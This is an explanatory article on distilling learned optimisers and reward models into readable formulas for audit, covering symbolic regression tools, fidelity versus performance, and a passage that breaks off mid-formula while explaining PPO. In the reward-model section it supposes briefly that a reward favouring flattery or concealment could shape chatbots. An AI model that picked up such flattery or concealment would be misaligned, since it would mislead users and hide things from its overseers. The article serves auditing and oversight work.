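# Distilling learned optimisation rules and reward models into human-readable code for audit

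## What is distilled, into what form, and what an auditor wants from it

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs improve. This requires an update rule, which turns gradients or experience into a change in the weights, and some measure of which outputs are good. Engineers have traditionally written both by hand, but either can now be a neural network itself. The rule or measure then exists only as a large table of numbers that nobody can read.

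Symbolic distillation is one way to audit a learned optimiser or reward model. An analyst feeds inputs to the original network, called the teacher, records its outputs, and searches for a short surrogate that behaves in nearly the same way. The surrogate may be a formula, a decision tree, a program, or a rubric, meaning written grading criteria that a language model applies. A person can then check the surrogate for anything that should not influence training. Most of the difficulty lies in establishing whether the findings also apply to the teacher.

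### Learned update rules

The simplest hand-written update rule is gradient descent. Write x(t) for the weights after t steps and f for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. The gradient ∇f(x(t)) gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew, so the rule moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

x(t+1) = x(t) − α∇f(x(t))

The constant α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, a weight of 2.0 whose gradient is 3 becomes 1.7. Adam, long the standard choice for large networks, adds running averages of past gradients and of their squares. It is still just a few lines of arithmetic, and an engineer can work out on paper how it will handle a tiny or huge gradient.

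Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, kept the shape of this equation and put the output of a network g where the fixed step had been:

x(t+1) = x(t) + g(∇f(x(t)), φ)

φ stands for the weights of g. Their g was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, so its output depends on earlier gradients as well as the latest one. Meta-training produces a learned optimiser by searching for a good φ. It draws a problem at random, uses g to train a model on that problem for a number of steps, and adds up the loss at every step. It then changes φ by ordinary gradient descent to reduce that total, and repeats the process with another problem.

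In that work, the same small g, with two layers of 20 units, handled every weight of the model separately and kept a separate memory for each. This makes distillation far easier, because the formula only has to map one gradient and a little memory to one number, rather than take in a whole model at once.

The experiments also show why someone might want the formula. Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained g on a small classifier of handwritten digits, where it beat Adam and three other standard rules with tuned learning rates. It kept its lead when they doubled the classifier's units or added a second layer. It stopped working when they changed the classifier's activation function, the simple operation that each unit applies to its input, from a sigmoid to a ReLU. Nobody could have read that limit off the weights of g, so they had to run the optimiser to find it.

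Generalisation of this kind has been the field's main problem since. VeLO, a learned optimiser from 2022, took 4,000 TPU-months of meta-training, roughly ten times the computation behind GPT-3, and still failed on models above 600 million parameters. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) used 4.5 GPU hours of meta-training on four tiny image-classification tasks. The resulting rule trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model stably and outperformed well-tuned AdamW, the common variant of Adam. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) improved the meta-training of the same design and reports that the resulting optimiser outperformed AdamW on every task tested and was competitive with Muon, a strong recent hand-designed optimiser, on language modelling.

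The only opaque part of Celo2 is a small network that computes a proposed change for each weight. Hand-written code then orthogonalises and rescales the proposed changes for the main weight matrices, and the user sets the learning rate. An auditor would therefore need a surrogate only for the network. Moudgil and colleagues say that learned optimisers have seen limited practical adoption, so the case for auditing them rests mostly on what could happen if they became widely used. A rule with a hidden quirk would act on every weight of every model trained with it.

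### Reward models

Reward models, the other kind of teacher, are already in wide use. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, and a second training process then pushes a chatbot towards responses with high numbers. The reward model itself learns from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one. The labels can come from paid annotators, experts, another AI system or an automatic check of the answer.

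Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a hidden strength and the chance of winning a comparison is that item's share of the combined strength. With each strength written as the exponential of a score r, the model becomes

P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r2 − r1))

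Suppose a reward model scores one answer at 2.0 and another at 1.0. The formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick the first answer 73% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first answer and 1.31 if the annotator picked the second. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty over all pairs.

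Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, concludes that a reward model is a proxy fitted to comparisons and that its raw score has no absolute meaning. A surrogate that scores all the answers to a prompt five points too high therefore still gives the right preference probabilities. Stretching the scale does change the probabilities. Scores of 4 and 2 keep the same winner but raise the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. A surrogate can therefore pick the same winner as its teacher in every pair and still misstate how strongly the teacher prefers it. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging reward models on accuracy over unseen pairs, on calibration (whether the stated probabilities match actual frequencies) and on the behaviour of the models trained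 with them, and the same checks make sense for a surrogate.

The reward model's score reflects whatever the annotators responded to on the prompts they saw. If they tended to favour long answers, the score will partly reward length. Training passes any such preference on to the chatbot, so the reward model is an obvious place for an auditor to look.

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more often in their answers, with uses of "goblin" rising by 175%. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the company traced the habit to a reward signal that accidentally favoured creature metaphors and was used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI says in *Where the goblins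 came from* that it retired the personality, removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it showed the same habit.

Goblins are harmless, but a reward that favoured flattery or concealment would have shaped the models in the same way, with more serious results. OpenAI found the cause by working backwards from the odd behaviour of finished models. With a readable version of the reward, someone could have looked, before training began, for a term that favours creature words. An auditor wants a surrogate to show which inputs move the output, in which direction, and under what conditions their treatment changes. A surrogate would have helped here only if it had kept the creature words, and one that must be short has to leave something out.

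### The search for a formula

Symbolic regression is the most developed way to turn a network into something readable. It searches for a short mathematical expression that fits a set of data. Its use inside neural networks goes back to *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, by Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020). They trained networks to predict the motion of simulated particles, fitted formulas to the part of each network that computed the interaction between two particles, and in many cases recovered the force law that had generated the simulation. The search worked mainly where they had forced the network to pass few numbers between particles.

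The current tool is *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), a software package for networks written in PyTorch, a common programming library. It uses PySR, an open-source symbolic regression program, to run the search.

1. Query the teacher. SymTorch wraps the chosen part of the network, runs sample data through it and records each input with its output. These records are the fitting data. Where the part has several outputs, each gets a formula of its own.
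2. Create several populations of candidate expressions. The program stores each one as a tree: x0·x0 + 2 has a plus at the top, with a multiplication on one branch and the number 2 on the other.
3. Draw a few candidates at random, usually two, and compare them on a measure that combines accuracy with brevity. The fitter one usually wins, though chance plays a part.
4. Copy the winner and alter the copy. A mutation changes, adds or removes a node of the tree. A crossover swaps branches between two trees. The program may then keep or reject the result.
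5. After each round, simplify the algebra (x + x + x becomes 3x), tune the constants, and now and then move expressions between populations.
6. All the while, keep a list of the most accurate expression found so far at each level of complexity.

According to PySR's *Features and Options*, an expression's complexity is by default the number of operators, constants and variable occurrences it contains, so x0·x0 has complexity 3. Users can change these weights, and SymTorch by default counts a sine or an exponential as three. A complexity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings used to calculate it.

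The search ends with a list, and someone or something has to choose from it. PySR computes a score for each expression from the one before it on the list:

score = −(log loss_j − log loss_(j−1)) / (complexity_j − complexity_(j−1))

In words, it is the fall in the logarithm of the loss for each added unit of complexity. A worked example in PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, the opening page of the program's documentation, uses 100 made-up data points with five input variables. The true relation is y = 2.5382·cos(x3) + x0² − 0.5. The list begins like this:

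| Expression | Complexity | Loss (mean squared error) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.432 | 1 | 42.354 | 0 |
| x0·x0 | 3 | 3.437 | 1.256 |
| x0·x0 − 0.281 | 5 | 3.358 | 0.012 |

Going from a bare constant to x0·x0 divides the loss by about 12.3. The logarithm of 12.3 is 2.51, and dividing that by the two added units of complexity gives a score of 1.256. Subtracting a constant adds two more units and lowers the loss by only about 2%, for a score of 0.012. x0·x0 is therefore the clear choice among these three rows.

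It is also badly incomplete, since the true relation contains a cosine of x3, which x0·x0 omits. The cosine first appears at complexity 6, and the exact formula at complexity 10. Had the user capped the search at complexity 5, the output would have been a neat expression with an excellent score and a whole variable missing. The only sign of the problem would have been the remaining loss of 3.4, since the score column would not have revealed it.

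Tan and colleagues describe choosing the expression with the highest score. By default, PySR first discards every expression whose loss exceeds 1.5 times that of the most accurate one, then chooses the highest-scoring expression among those left. This difference can change the result. In the documentation's example, the exact formula has zero loss and so an infinite score. If noise had left it with a loss of 0.1, its score would fall to about 0.45, because the expression before it has a loss of 0.246. Choosing by score alone would then select x0·x0, which the 1.5 rule would exclude. An auditor who receives a distilled formula should ask for the whole list of expressions and the rule used to choose from it.

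The search minimises a loss averaged over the fitting data. If the teacher behaves unusually on one input in ten thousand, failing to reproduce that behaviour adds almost nothing to the loss, so the search is unlikely to add the complexity needed to capture it.

Symbolic regression also copes badly with many inputs, because the number of possible expressions grows too quickly. Cranmer and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the problem. If two nested functions each have a billion candidate formulas, a joint search faces 10¹⁸ combinations, but if a network has already learned the functions as separate parts, each can be searched on its own, with a billion candidates each. This helps with a learned optimiser that handles one weight at a time. A reward model for chat, however, takes pages of text as input, which don't come with a short list of variables for a formula to combine. Someone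 must first decide which features of the text to measure, or replace formulas with programs and rubrics, which can take in text directly.

### Fidelity and performance

An auditor who wants to learn about the teacher needs a surrogate with high fidelity, meaning that its outputs closely match the teacher's. Fidelity is easy to confuse with performance, which is how well the surrogate does the job the teacher was meant to do, but high performance does not make up for low fidelity.

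In Cranmer and colleagues' dark-matter study, the distilled formula predicted unfamiliar cases well but described the network poorly on them. They trained a network to predict how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter from the clumps nearby, and kept the densest 20% of cases out of training. On the training cases, the network's average error was 0.0634 and the distilled formula's was 0.0811. On the dense cases, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.0892. This makes the formula useful for physics, because it still predicts well where the network does not. But it describes the network worst on those same cases, where the gap between their average errors means their predictions must differ by at least 0.053 on average. Someone who had only the formula would have wrongly expected the network to do well on dense clumps.

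Part of the reason is that, after the search, Cranmer and colleagues tuned the formula's constants again on the simulation data, not on the network's outputs. This is sensible for a scientist but a mistake for an auditor, because it moves the surrogate closer to the truth and possibly further from the teacher.

Tan and colleagues found something similar with the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. The network predicted better than the formula distilled from it on the single trajectory used for training, but the formula had a much lower average error over 200 new trajectories. They suspect that the network had learned piecemeal shortcuts that did not generalise. A smooth formula leaves these out, but in a reward model they would be the main thing an auditor looks for.

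Distilled formulas are not usually more accurate than their neural teachers, though. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) reports that on problems from materials science and chemistry, the teachers generally had the lowest prediction errors, and the distilled versions gave up varying amounts of accuracy to be more compact. One variant consists purely of symbolic expressions. Another adds linear correction terms, which give it more capacity to fit the data but make it longer to read. The method then prunes selected models a second time to produce formulas short enough for their physical meaning to be plain.

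The formula that describes a model more faithfully can also be the one that gets the task wrong. Tan and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the arithmetic of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. For the product of two three-digit numbers, the selected formula was x0·x1 plus an extra term, x1 / (1.66 − 31.3·sin(x0)). Plain x0·x1 was also among the candidates. It always gives the correct product, but it describes the model less well because the model makes systematic errors. The sine should probably not be taken literally, since SymTorch's default operators are addition, multiplication, 1/x, sine and exponential, and any irregularity in the data has to be expressed with those. The extra term supports only the modest claim that the errors have some pattern.

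### Explaining a teacher and replacing it

How much fidelity an auditor needs depends on what happens to the teacher afterwards. SymTorch supports two uses, and they carry different risks.

A distilled formula can be used to explain a teacher network that remains in use. SymTorch's SLIME method explains a network's behaviour near one chosen input. It takes the real examples nearest that input, adds synthetic points scattered around it, and fits a formula to the network's outputs on all of them. An older method, LIME, does much the same with a straight-line approximation. On eight tabular datasets, SLIME matched the network more closely than LIME did. The match is still local, so it gives no evidence that the formula holds for distant inputs. An explanation that omits something the teacher does also gives the auditor false confidence. For example, a reward model with a bonus for flattery would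 still reward flattery if the explanation left the bonus out.

In the other use, the formula replaces the teacher. SymTorch's switch_to_symbolic command removes the neural component and runs the chosen expression instead. Any difference between the formula and the teacher is now a change in the system, which may make it perform worse, and ordinary testing can measure by how much. The difference can't mislead the auditor in the same way, because the auditor reads the same expression that the system runs. If a team distils a learned optimiser into a formula, deletes the network and trains with the formula instead, the auditor has to judge whether the formula is acceptable, and how well it matched the network hardly matters.

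That argument holds in full only when the formula replaces the whole teacher and a person can read it. Tan and colleagues also replaced some of the internal feed-forward layers of a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with formulas. Replacing one layer raised throughput by 2.4% and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 0.444. Replacing four raised throughput by 9.8% and perplexity by up to 3 points. To make the search for formulas feasible, they first reduced each layer's inputs to 32 numbers, each a weighted mixture of the layer's activations, and its outputs to 8. The model runs these explicit formulas, but their variables are unnamed mixtures, and everything around them is still a neural network. SymTorch also lets the rest of the model continue training after the swap, so the weights around a formula can change while the formula stays fixed. An auditor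 who checked the formula before that training would have to check again what the model does with its output.

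## Fitting a formula to a recurrent learned optimiser

*Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was the first general attempt to turn learned optimisers into formulas. It distilled LSTMs, the kind of recurrent network that Andrychowicz and colleagues had used. LSTM optimisers need a lot of computing resources to run because they store a separate memory for every weight of the model they are training. Zheng and colleagues therefore wanted formulas that could replace the networks as well as explain them.

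### From recorded runs to an expression

Earlier researchers had searched for symbolic update rules directly, which meant testing each candidate on a real training task. Such a search becomes very slow as the number of possible expressions grows. Zheng and colleagues first use ordinary meta-training to find a good rule in the form of a network, so symbolic regression only has to find a formula that imitates it.

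1. Meta-train an LSTM optimiser. For the formula below, it practised on randomly initialised copies of LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits.
2. Run the finished optimiser on a task. At every step, record the gradients it received and the change it made.
3. Hand symbolic regression the 20 most recent gradients as separate variables, all rescaled to the same variance.
4. Let the search build expressions from 13 operators. Eight are the building blocks of hand-written optimisers: the four arithmetic operations, squares, square roots, powers and exponentials. The other five (tanh, asinh, sinh, ReLU and erfc) resemble the activation functions of neural networks or the clipping that engineers often add to an optimiser.
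5. Choose one expression from the resulting list.

They used 5,000 recorded samples. The search took about five hours on an ordinary processor, against three to ten minutes for the meta-training.

### Reading the formula

Write G(t) for the gradient of one weight at step t. The published example is

Δx(t) = 0.013 · e^(−0.835·asinh(t)) · [erfc(sinh(G(t)) + c0·tanh(G(t)) + c1·tanh(G(t−1)) + … + c19·tanh(G(t−19))) − 1]

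The factor in front of the bracket is a step size that shrinks over time. Because asinh grows like a logarithm, the exponential is close to (2t)^−0.835 after the first few steps. The step size falls from 0.013 at the start to about 0.0011 at step 10 and about 0.00016 at step 100.

Inside the bracket, erfc(z) falls from 2 to 0 as z rises and equals 1 when z is zero. Subtracting 1 gives a number between 1 and −1 with the opposite sign to z, so a positive gradient lowers the weight, as it should. This also acts as soft clipping, because the change can never exceed the step size in front, however large the gradient. The sum of tanh terms brings in older gradients, and each tanh limits how much a single one can contribute. Zheng and colleagues label this sum "momentum", after the common technique of continuing to move in the direction of recent steps.

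A formula like this lets an auditor work out things that would be hard to get from a table of network weights. For instance, adding up the largest possible changes shows that no weight can move by more than about 0.066 in the first 100 steps. This limit holds for the formula, but the LSTM may exceed it.

Two details make the formula hard to interpret fully. First, the paper omits the values of c0 to c19 for simplicity, and the label "momentum" depends on them. If they are positive and shrink for older gradients, the sum is momentum. If one of them is large and negative, the optimiser would counteract a gradient from some steps earlier, which is a different rule. Second, the formula contains the step number t, although the LSTM received only gradients. The network may count steps in its memory, or t may stand in for something else that changes over an ordinary training run, such as the typical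 size of the gradients. Records from ordinary runs can't easily separate these explanations, because both would look the same.

### A test on rules with known answers

Zheng and colleagues also ran the search on optimisers whose formulas they already knew, using gradients from training ResNet-50, an image classifier. They scored each formula the search found with R², the share of the variation in the optimiser's outputs that the formula accounts for. A perfect match scores 1, and a formula no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

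| True rule | Formula the search returned | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent: −0.01·G(t) | −0.01·G(t) | 1.0 |
| Momentum with a decay of 0.6 | G(t) + 0.6·G(t−1) + 0.35·G(t−2) + 0.22·G(t−3) + 0.12·G(t−4) + 0.05·asinh(G(t−5) + G(t−6)) | 0.97 |
| Invented: G(t)² + G(t−1) + 2·G(t−2) + e^G(t−4) | 0.997·G(t)² + 2·tanh(0.47·G(t−1) + G(t−2) − 0.101·G(t−9)) + 1.0007 + G(t−4) | 0.98 |
| Adam | A weighted sum of gradients and asinh terms, divided by the root of a weighted sum of squares | 0.89 |

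In true momentum, each gradient counts 0.6 times as much as the one after it, which gives weights of 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216, 0.130, 0.078 and so on, starting from the newest. The search recovered the first five weights almost correctly, then combined the next two gradients inside an asinh. Since asinh(x) is close to x for small x, this term represents a real effect, the small contribution of gradients five and six steps back, but true momentum has no asinh. Adam has no asinh either, and Zheng and colleagues call the asinh terms in the formula recovered for it noisy.

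So an asinh in the formula for an unknown optimiser could be a real feature of the network, a rough stand-in for one, or noise, and the formula alone cannot show which. Zheng and colleagues suggest that tanh terms may correctly reflect the tanh units inside an LSTM, but their own check makes this hard to rely on. For one LSTM, they repeated the search without the hyperbolic functions and got a formula of similar form, with plain powers of the gradients in place of sinh and asinh. Its R² was 0.53, compared with 0.54 for the first formula. Since the two formulas fit about equally well, the fit gives no reason to think that sinh or asinh is a real feature of the network.

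The invented rule is the most worrying row for an auditor. Its true formula contains an exponential, e^G(t−4), which the search replaced with 1 + G(t−4). The two are almost equal near zero, where most of the recorded gradients presumably lay, but for a gradient of 5 the exponential gives 148 and the replacement gives 6. The search also put the terms for G(t−1) and G(t−2) inside a tanh, which caps their total at 2. The fitted formula therefore reached an R² of 0.98 while omitting the term most likely to ruin a training run and adding a safety limit that the true rule doesn't have.

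The paper's appendix repeats the exercise on two small problems, a bumpy mathematical function and a digit classifier, with much weaker results. Momentum scored 0.83 and 0.85, but Adam scored 0.25 and 0.31, so the search left most of this well-known rule's behaviour unexplained. Zheng and colleagues cite these scores as further evidence that the method is reliable, which is hard to accept for Adam. The test also used an easy version of Adam, with a decay of 0.9 for both running averages. At the common setting of 0.999 for the squared gradients, 98% of that average would come from gradients more than 20 steps old, which the formula never receives.

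The recovery test is still one of the most useful parts of the paper, and anyone who distils an optimiser could copy it by running the same search on a known rule, with the same kind of data, and checking which terms appear that are not in the rule. An odd term deserves more trust if it reappears with new random seeds and a changed set of operators. It deserves even more if the teacher is then queried on the inputs where the term matters most, such as very large gradients, and its outputs match the formula's predictions.

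### The formulas against their teachers

Zheng and colleagues compared six learned optimisers, the teachers, with the formulas fitted to them. They meta-trained each teacher on a small digit classifier, then used both the teacher and its formula to train a deeper one. Lower loss is better. The next part explains the measures in the last two columns.

| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Formula's loss | Temporal perception field | Mapping complexity |
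|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM given raw gradients | 0.23 | 0.33 | 25.2 | 182.9 |
| The same with improved meta-training | 0.19 | 0.33 | 27.4 | 220.6 |
| LSTM given Adam-style inputs | 0.12 | 0.14 | 5.3, 2.4 | 104.7 |
| The same with improved meta-training | 0.11 | 0.12 | 5.7, 3.1 | 121.4 |
| Smaller LSTM given Adam-style inputs | 0.09 | 0.10 | 5.5, 2.2 | 80.3 |
| Smaller LSTM given further inputs | 0.08 | 0.09 | 4.6, 2.0, 4.1 | 67.0 |

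The formula did worse than its teacher in all six rows, though the individual gaps are uncertain because results varied a lot between runs (in the second row, the loss was 0.19 ± 0.16 for the LSTM and 0.33 ± 0.19 for the formula). In the first two rows, improved meta-training lowered the LSTM's loss from 0.23 to 0.19 but left the formula's at 0.33, so the formula seems to have missed whatever the network gained from the extra training.

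Nearly equal losses, as in the last row, show similar performance, but R² is more direct evidence of fidelity. On the two small problems, R² was 0.94 for the last teacher in the table but only 0.46 and 0.54 for the LSTM given raw gradients. The published example comes from an LSTM given raw gradients and has no reported R².

The teacher in the last row supplied the rule that Zheng and colleagues scaled up:

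Δx(t) = −Σ W · γ · tanh(feature / γ)

The sum runs over three features and a window of past steps, with a separate weight W for each combination. The first feature is the quantity Adam uses, the running average of gradients divided by the square root of the running average of their squares. The second is the latest gradient divided by the same root. The third is a variant of the first with adjustable exponents. The function γ·tanh(feature/γ) leaves small values almost unchanged and keeps all values between −γ and γ. The rule is therefore a weighted sum of softly clipped features, and much of its effectiveness comes from the features, which people wrote by hand and an auditor can read.

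This form matched the teacher with an R² of 0.88. The same form also appeared with different random seeds and when the LSTM was meta-trained on different problems, which is better evidence for it than the R² alone. The LSTM given raw gradients produced a different-looking formula for each of three problems. One resembled Adam. Another raised asinh(G) to the power 2.2, which is normally undefined for a negative gradient. The search program keeps the sign, so a negative number raised to a power stays negative. An auditor who didn't know this convention and took absolute values would get the direction of part of the update wrong whenever the recent gradients were negative.

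Zheng and colleagues then kept the form of the scaled-up rule and retuned its coefficients on ResNet-50, a network with 23.5 million weights. The retuned rule reached 95.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, against 95.31% for the best of twelve settings of ordinary gradient descent with momentum. On a larger network, ResNet-152, and a harder set of images, it reached 78.07%, lower than the 80.26% reached by gradient descent with a cosine-shaped learning-rate schedule.

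These accuracies are a fair test of the rule as a replacement for the LSTM, but they don't measure its fidelity to the LSTM. The coefficients had been retuned since they were matched to the LSTM, which raised the accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.3–94.4%, depending on the problem used for meta-training, to about 95.4%. Nobody ran the LSTM on these networks, because it needed too much memory, so nobody can check whether the formula would have behaved the same way there.

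Longer formulas were not always better. Among formulas distilled from the same teacher, one of complexity 10 gave 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and one of complexity 100 gave 95.4%. At complexity 200, accuracy fell to 12.0%, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The match to the teacher also improved and then worsened as formulas grew, so a longer formula won't necessarily give an auditor a more faithful account of the teacher.

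### Measuring memory and complexity

Zheng and colleagues proposed two numbers for comparing learned optimisers. The temporal perception field estimates how far back an optimiser looks. It is the average age of the gradients in the formula, weighted by the size of their coefficients:

field = Σ i·|c_i| / Σ |c_i|

Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient, so its field is 0. Momentum with decay β has a field of β/(1−β), which is 1.5 steps for β = 0.6 and 9 steps for β = 0.9. A teacher with several inputs has a separate field for each input.

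The two highest values in the table, 25.2 and 27.4, can't be right for the window described in the paper. The paper states that the window is 20 steps unless otherwise specified, and the appendix, which lists the sample size and the search settings, specifies no other. Twenty gradients have ages from 0 to 19, so their average age can't exceed 19, whatever the coefficients. A misprint is unlikely, because one of the paper's plots has an axis for the field that runs up to 35. Zheng and colleagues probably used a longer window here, and a field of 27.4 would require at least 29 steps. Until someone confirms the window, those two values are safe to read only as a sign of a long memory. Even then, the memory is a property of the formula, which explained about half of the variation in the outputs of the first of these LSTMs.

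Mapping complexity estimates how complicated an optimiser's rule is. The analyst sets a limit on the difference between the optimiser and the formula, finds the simplest formula within that limit, and uses its complexity as the estimate. A looser limit gives a lower estimate, so values are comparable only under the same limit.

The scores also depend on the choice of inputs. Gradient descent scores 1, and so does Adam if its main running average counts as an input. For momentum written out over past gradients, Zheng and colleagues estimate the score as half the square of the number of steps it takes for a gradient's weight to fade to 5%. With β = 0.9, that takes about 28 steps, so the score is roughly 400, more than twice that of the first LSTM in the table. The score is this high because the formula has no memory and must list every past gradient separately. With a stored velocity, an engineer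 would write the same rule in one line that multiplies the old velocity by 0.9 and adds the gradient.

The two measures led to one practical gain. They showed that the LSTM with Adam-style inputs had a fairly simple rule, which suggested that the network was bigger than necessary. Zheng and colleagues cut its two layers to one and shrank its input stage, and its loss fell from 0.12 to 0.09. They also suggest that optimisers with a longer memory learn faster on familiar problems and that simpler ones adapt better to new problems. These remain hypotheses because there were only six teachers, all related LSTMs. Zheng and colleagues describe the measures as a pilot effort.

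### Opening the network instead

Two years earlier, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) had studied the inner workings of the same kind of optimiser in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. They meta-trained recurrent optimisers on four tasks: linear regression, a mathematical function with a curved valley, and two small classifiers, the larger with 82,250 weights. On each task the learned optimiser beat three standard rules, momentum, Adam and RMSProp, even though the researchers had tried 2,500 random settings for each rule.

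Their optimisers received only the gradient. With h for the network's memory and k for the step, each optimiser has the form

h(k+1) = F(h(k), G(k))

x(k+1) = x(k) + w·h(k+1)

F updates the memory h, and the readout weights w turn h into a change in x. To see how an optimiser behaves at a given moment, the researchers froze h and plotted the change in x against the gradient. Familiar techniques are recognisable in this plot. The slope is the learning rate at that moment, momentum shifts the whole line up or down, and clipping flattens its ends.

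To explain why the plot changes during training, they looked for fixed points, which are memory states that stay the same as long as the input does. Near such a point, a straight-line approximation describes the network well, and the memory splits into separate components that each follow

v(k+1) = β·v(k) + α·G(k) + constant

This is the momentum rule with an added constant, and β and α can be calculated from the network's weights. On three of the tasks, one or two components accounted for nearly all of the optimiser's behaviour. For one optimiser trained on linear regression, the main component's β and α matched the best settings for ordinary momentum, and running that component alone reproduced the full network almost exactly. Few results in this area are as convincing, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted the behaviour from the mechanism and then checked it. With further meta-training,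 the optimiser outperformed momentum.

The optimisers used three other familiar techniques. They softly clipped large gradients, and did so more on tasks where these were common. They reduced the learning rate after a run of large gradients, as RMSProp does, by moving the memory towards states where the plot is less steep. On two of the tasks, linear regression and the digit classifier, they followed a learning-rate schedule that rose and then fell.

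The schedule may explain the unexplained t in Zheng and colleagues' formula. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed the optimiser only zeros, its memory kept changing along a path that does not affect the readout, so the optimiser's learning rate changed while the model's weights stayed fixed. The optimiser was in effect counting steps. The LSTM behind Zheng and colleagues' formula plausibly did the same, although it was a different network and nobody reports running this test on it.

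A formula fitted to recent gradients alone would miss such a clock. Suppose the same 20 gradients occur at step 30 and again at step 150. The network responds differently because its clock has advanced, but a formula that receives only those gradients must give the same output both times. Adding t as an input can fix this, if the analyst thinks to do so. An analyst could also detect the clock from outside the network by feeding in zeros for a varying number of steps and then a small gradient, but ordinary training runs rarely contain such a sequence.

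The optimiser trained on the digit classifier had two more features that a simple formula could easily miss. First, beyond some point, a larger gradient produced a smaller change. Maheswaranathan and colleagues saw this in several optimisers trained from different random seeds and could not explain its purpose. The erfc in the published formula flattens out at large gradients and does not reproduce this decline. Second, the optimiser used lower learning rates for biases, the constants a network adds at each layer, than for other weights, and higher rates for later layers. It had no direct information about which layer a weight belonged to, and probably used the size of the gradients as a partial clue. A formula fitted to records from all layers together would tend to average out these differences.

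Analysing the network's internals could also miss an unusual response to rare gradients, because the straight-line approximation holds only near the fixed points. The four tasks were small, and each meta-training run lasted 200 steps. Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they isolated separate mechanisms without a complete picture of how these fit together. They named symbolic regression as one way to extract a compact optimiser, but their study produced no formula that could replace the network. For an audit, the two approaches work best together, because the formula is a specific claim about the teacher and the internal analysis helps auditors find where that claim might fail.

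### Later work

Both studies are several years old, and learned optimisers have changed since. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* describes the move from LSTMs to small networks without recurrent memory. In Celo2, the optimiser from Moudgil and colleagues, hand-written code keeps the running averages and passes them to the network as inputs. A hidden clock is much less of a worry in this design, because the memory is in code that an auditor can read. The results of Zheng and colleagues also suggest that richer inputs leave a simpler rule for the network to learn, though they give symbolic regression more variables to search through.

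Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, compared learned and hand-written optimisers by the distribution of their updates and by how they treat symmetries in the model (changes to its weights that leave its output the same). *Opening the AI black box* (2024) combines the study of a network's internals with the symbolic approach. It converts the hidden states of a recurrent network into bits or integers, then writes a Python program that reproduces the network's behaviour. This conversion suits its test problems, which involve only bits and integers, but would be much harder for an optimiser, whose memory takes continuous values. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) applied symbolic distillation to learned update rules for reinforcement learning.

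Other researchers have dropped the teacher and returned to learning symbolic rules directly. Song, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Symbolic Optimizer Learning*, built a symbolic model that learns on the target task and converts directly into a formula. Finkelstein and Brum (2026), in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, used symbolic regression to search for rules built from components of common optimisers. In 25 of 30 small tests, they found a rule that beat the best tuned standard optimiser. Fidelity is not an issue with these methods because there is no hidden network for the formula to misrepresent.

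The formula printed in a paper may not be the whole rule. In *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) learned rules that update each layer of a small network using only nearby information. Each rule is a weighted sum of simple products of inputs, weights and outputs, and training pushes many of the coefficients towards zero. On a reduced version of the handwritten-digit task, the learned rules reached 67% accuracy, against 71% for standard training. To keep the equations legible, they print only the largest terms of each rule. The smaller terms are still part of the rule, so an auditor would need the full list of coefficients.

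## From a learned policy-update penalty to two lines of code

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. Its update rule can include a learned penalty on how far its behaviour moves in one update. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compute such a penalty, then replaced the network with a formula that fits in two lines of code. They plotted the network's behaviour, picked out the features that seemed to matter, and built the formula from those instead of using symbolic regression. They also reported a feature they had left out, so the case shows what such an omission means for an auditor.

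### How PPO limits an update

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training repeatedly runs the current policy, records what happens, and makes the actions that turned out well more likely. The advantage A of an action is the total reward expected after taking it, minus the policy's average total reward from the same situation. The ratio r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30, r is 1.5.

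The simplest objective is the average of r·A over the recorded actions, which grows when good actions become more likely and bad ones less likely. Nothing in it tells the update when to stop, and the advantages describe the old policy, so they become less reliable as the new one moves away. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) warns that maximising this objective without a constraint makes the updates far too large. The method it introduced, PPO, maximises the average of

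min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

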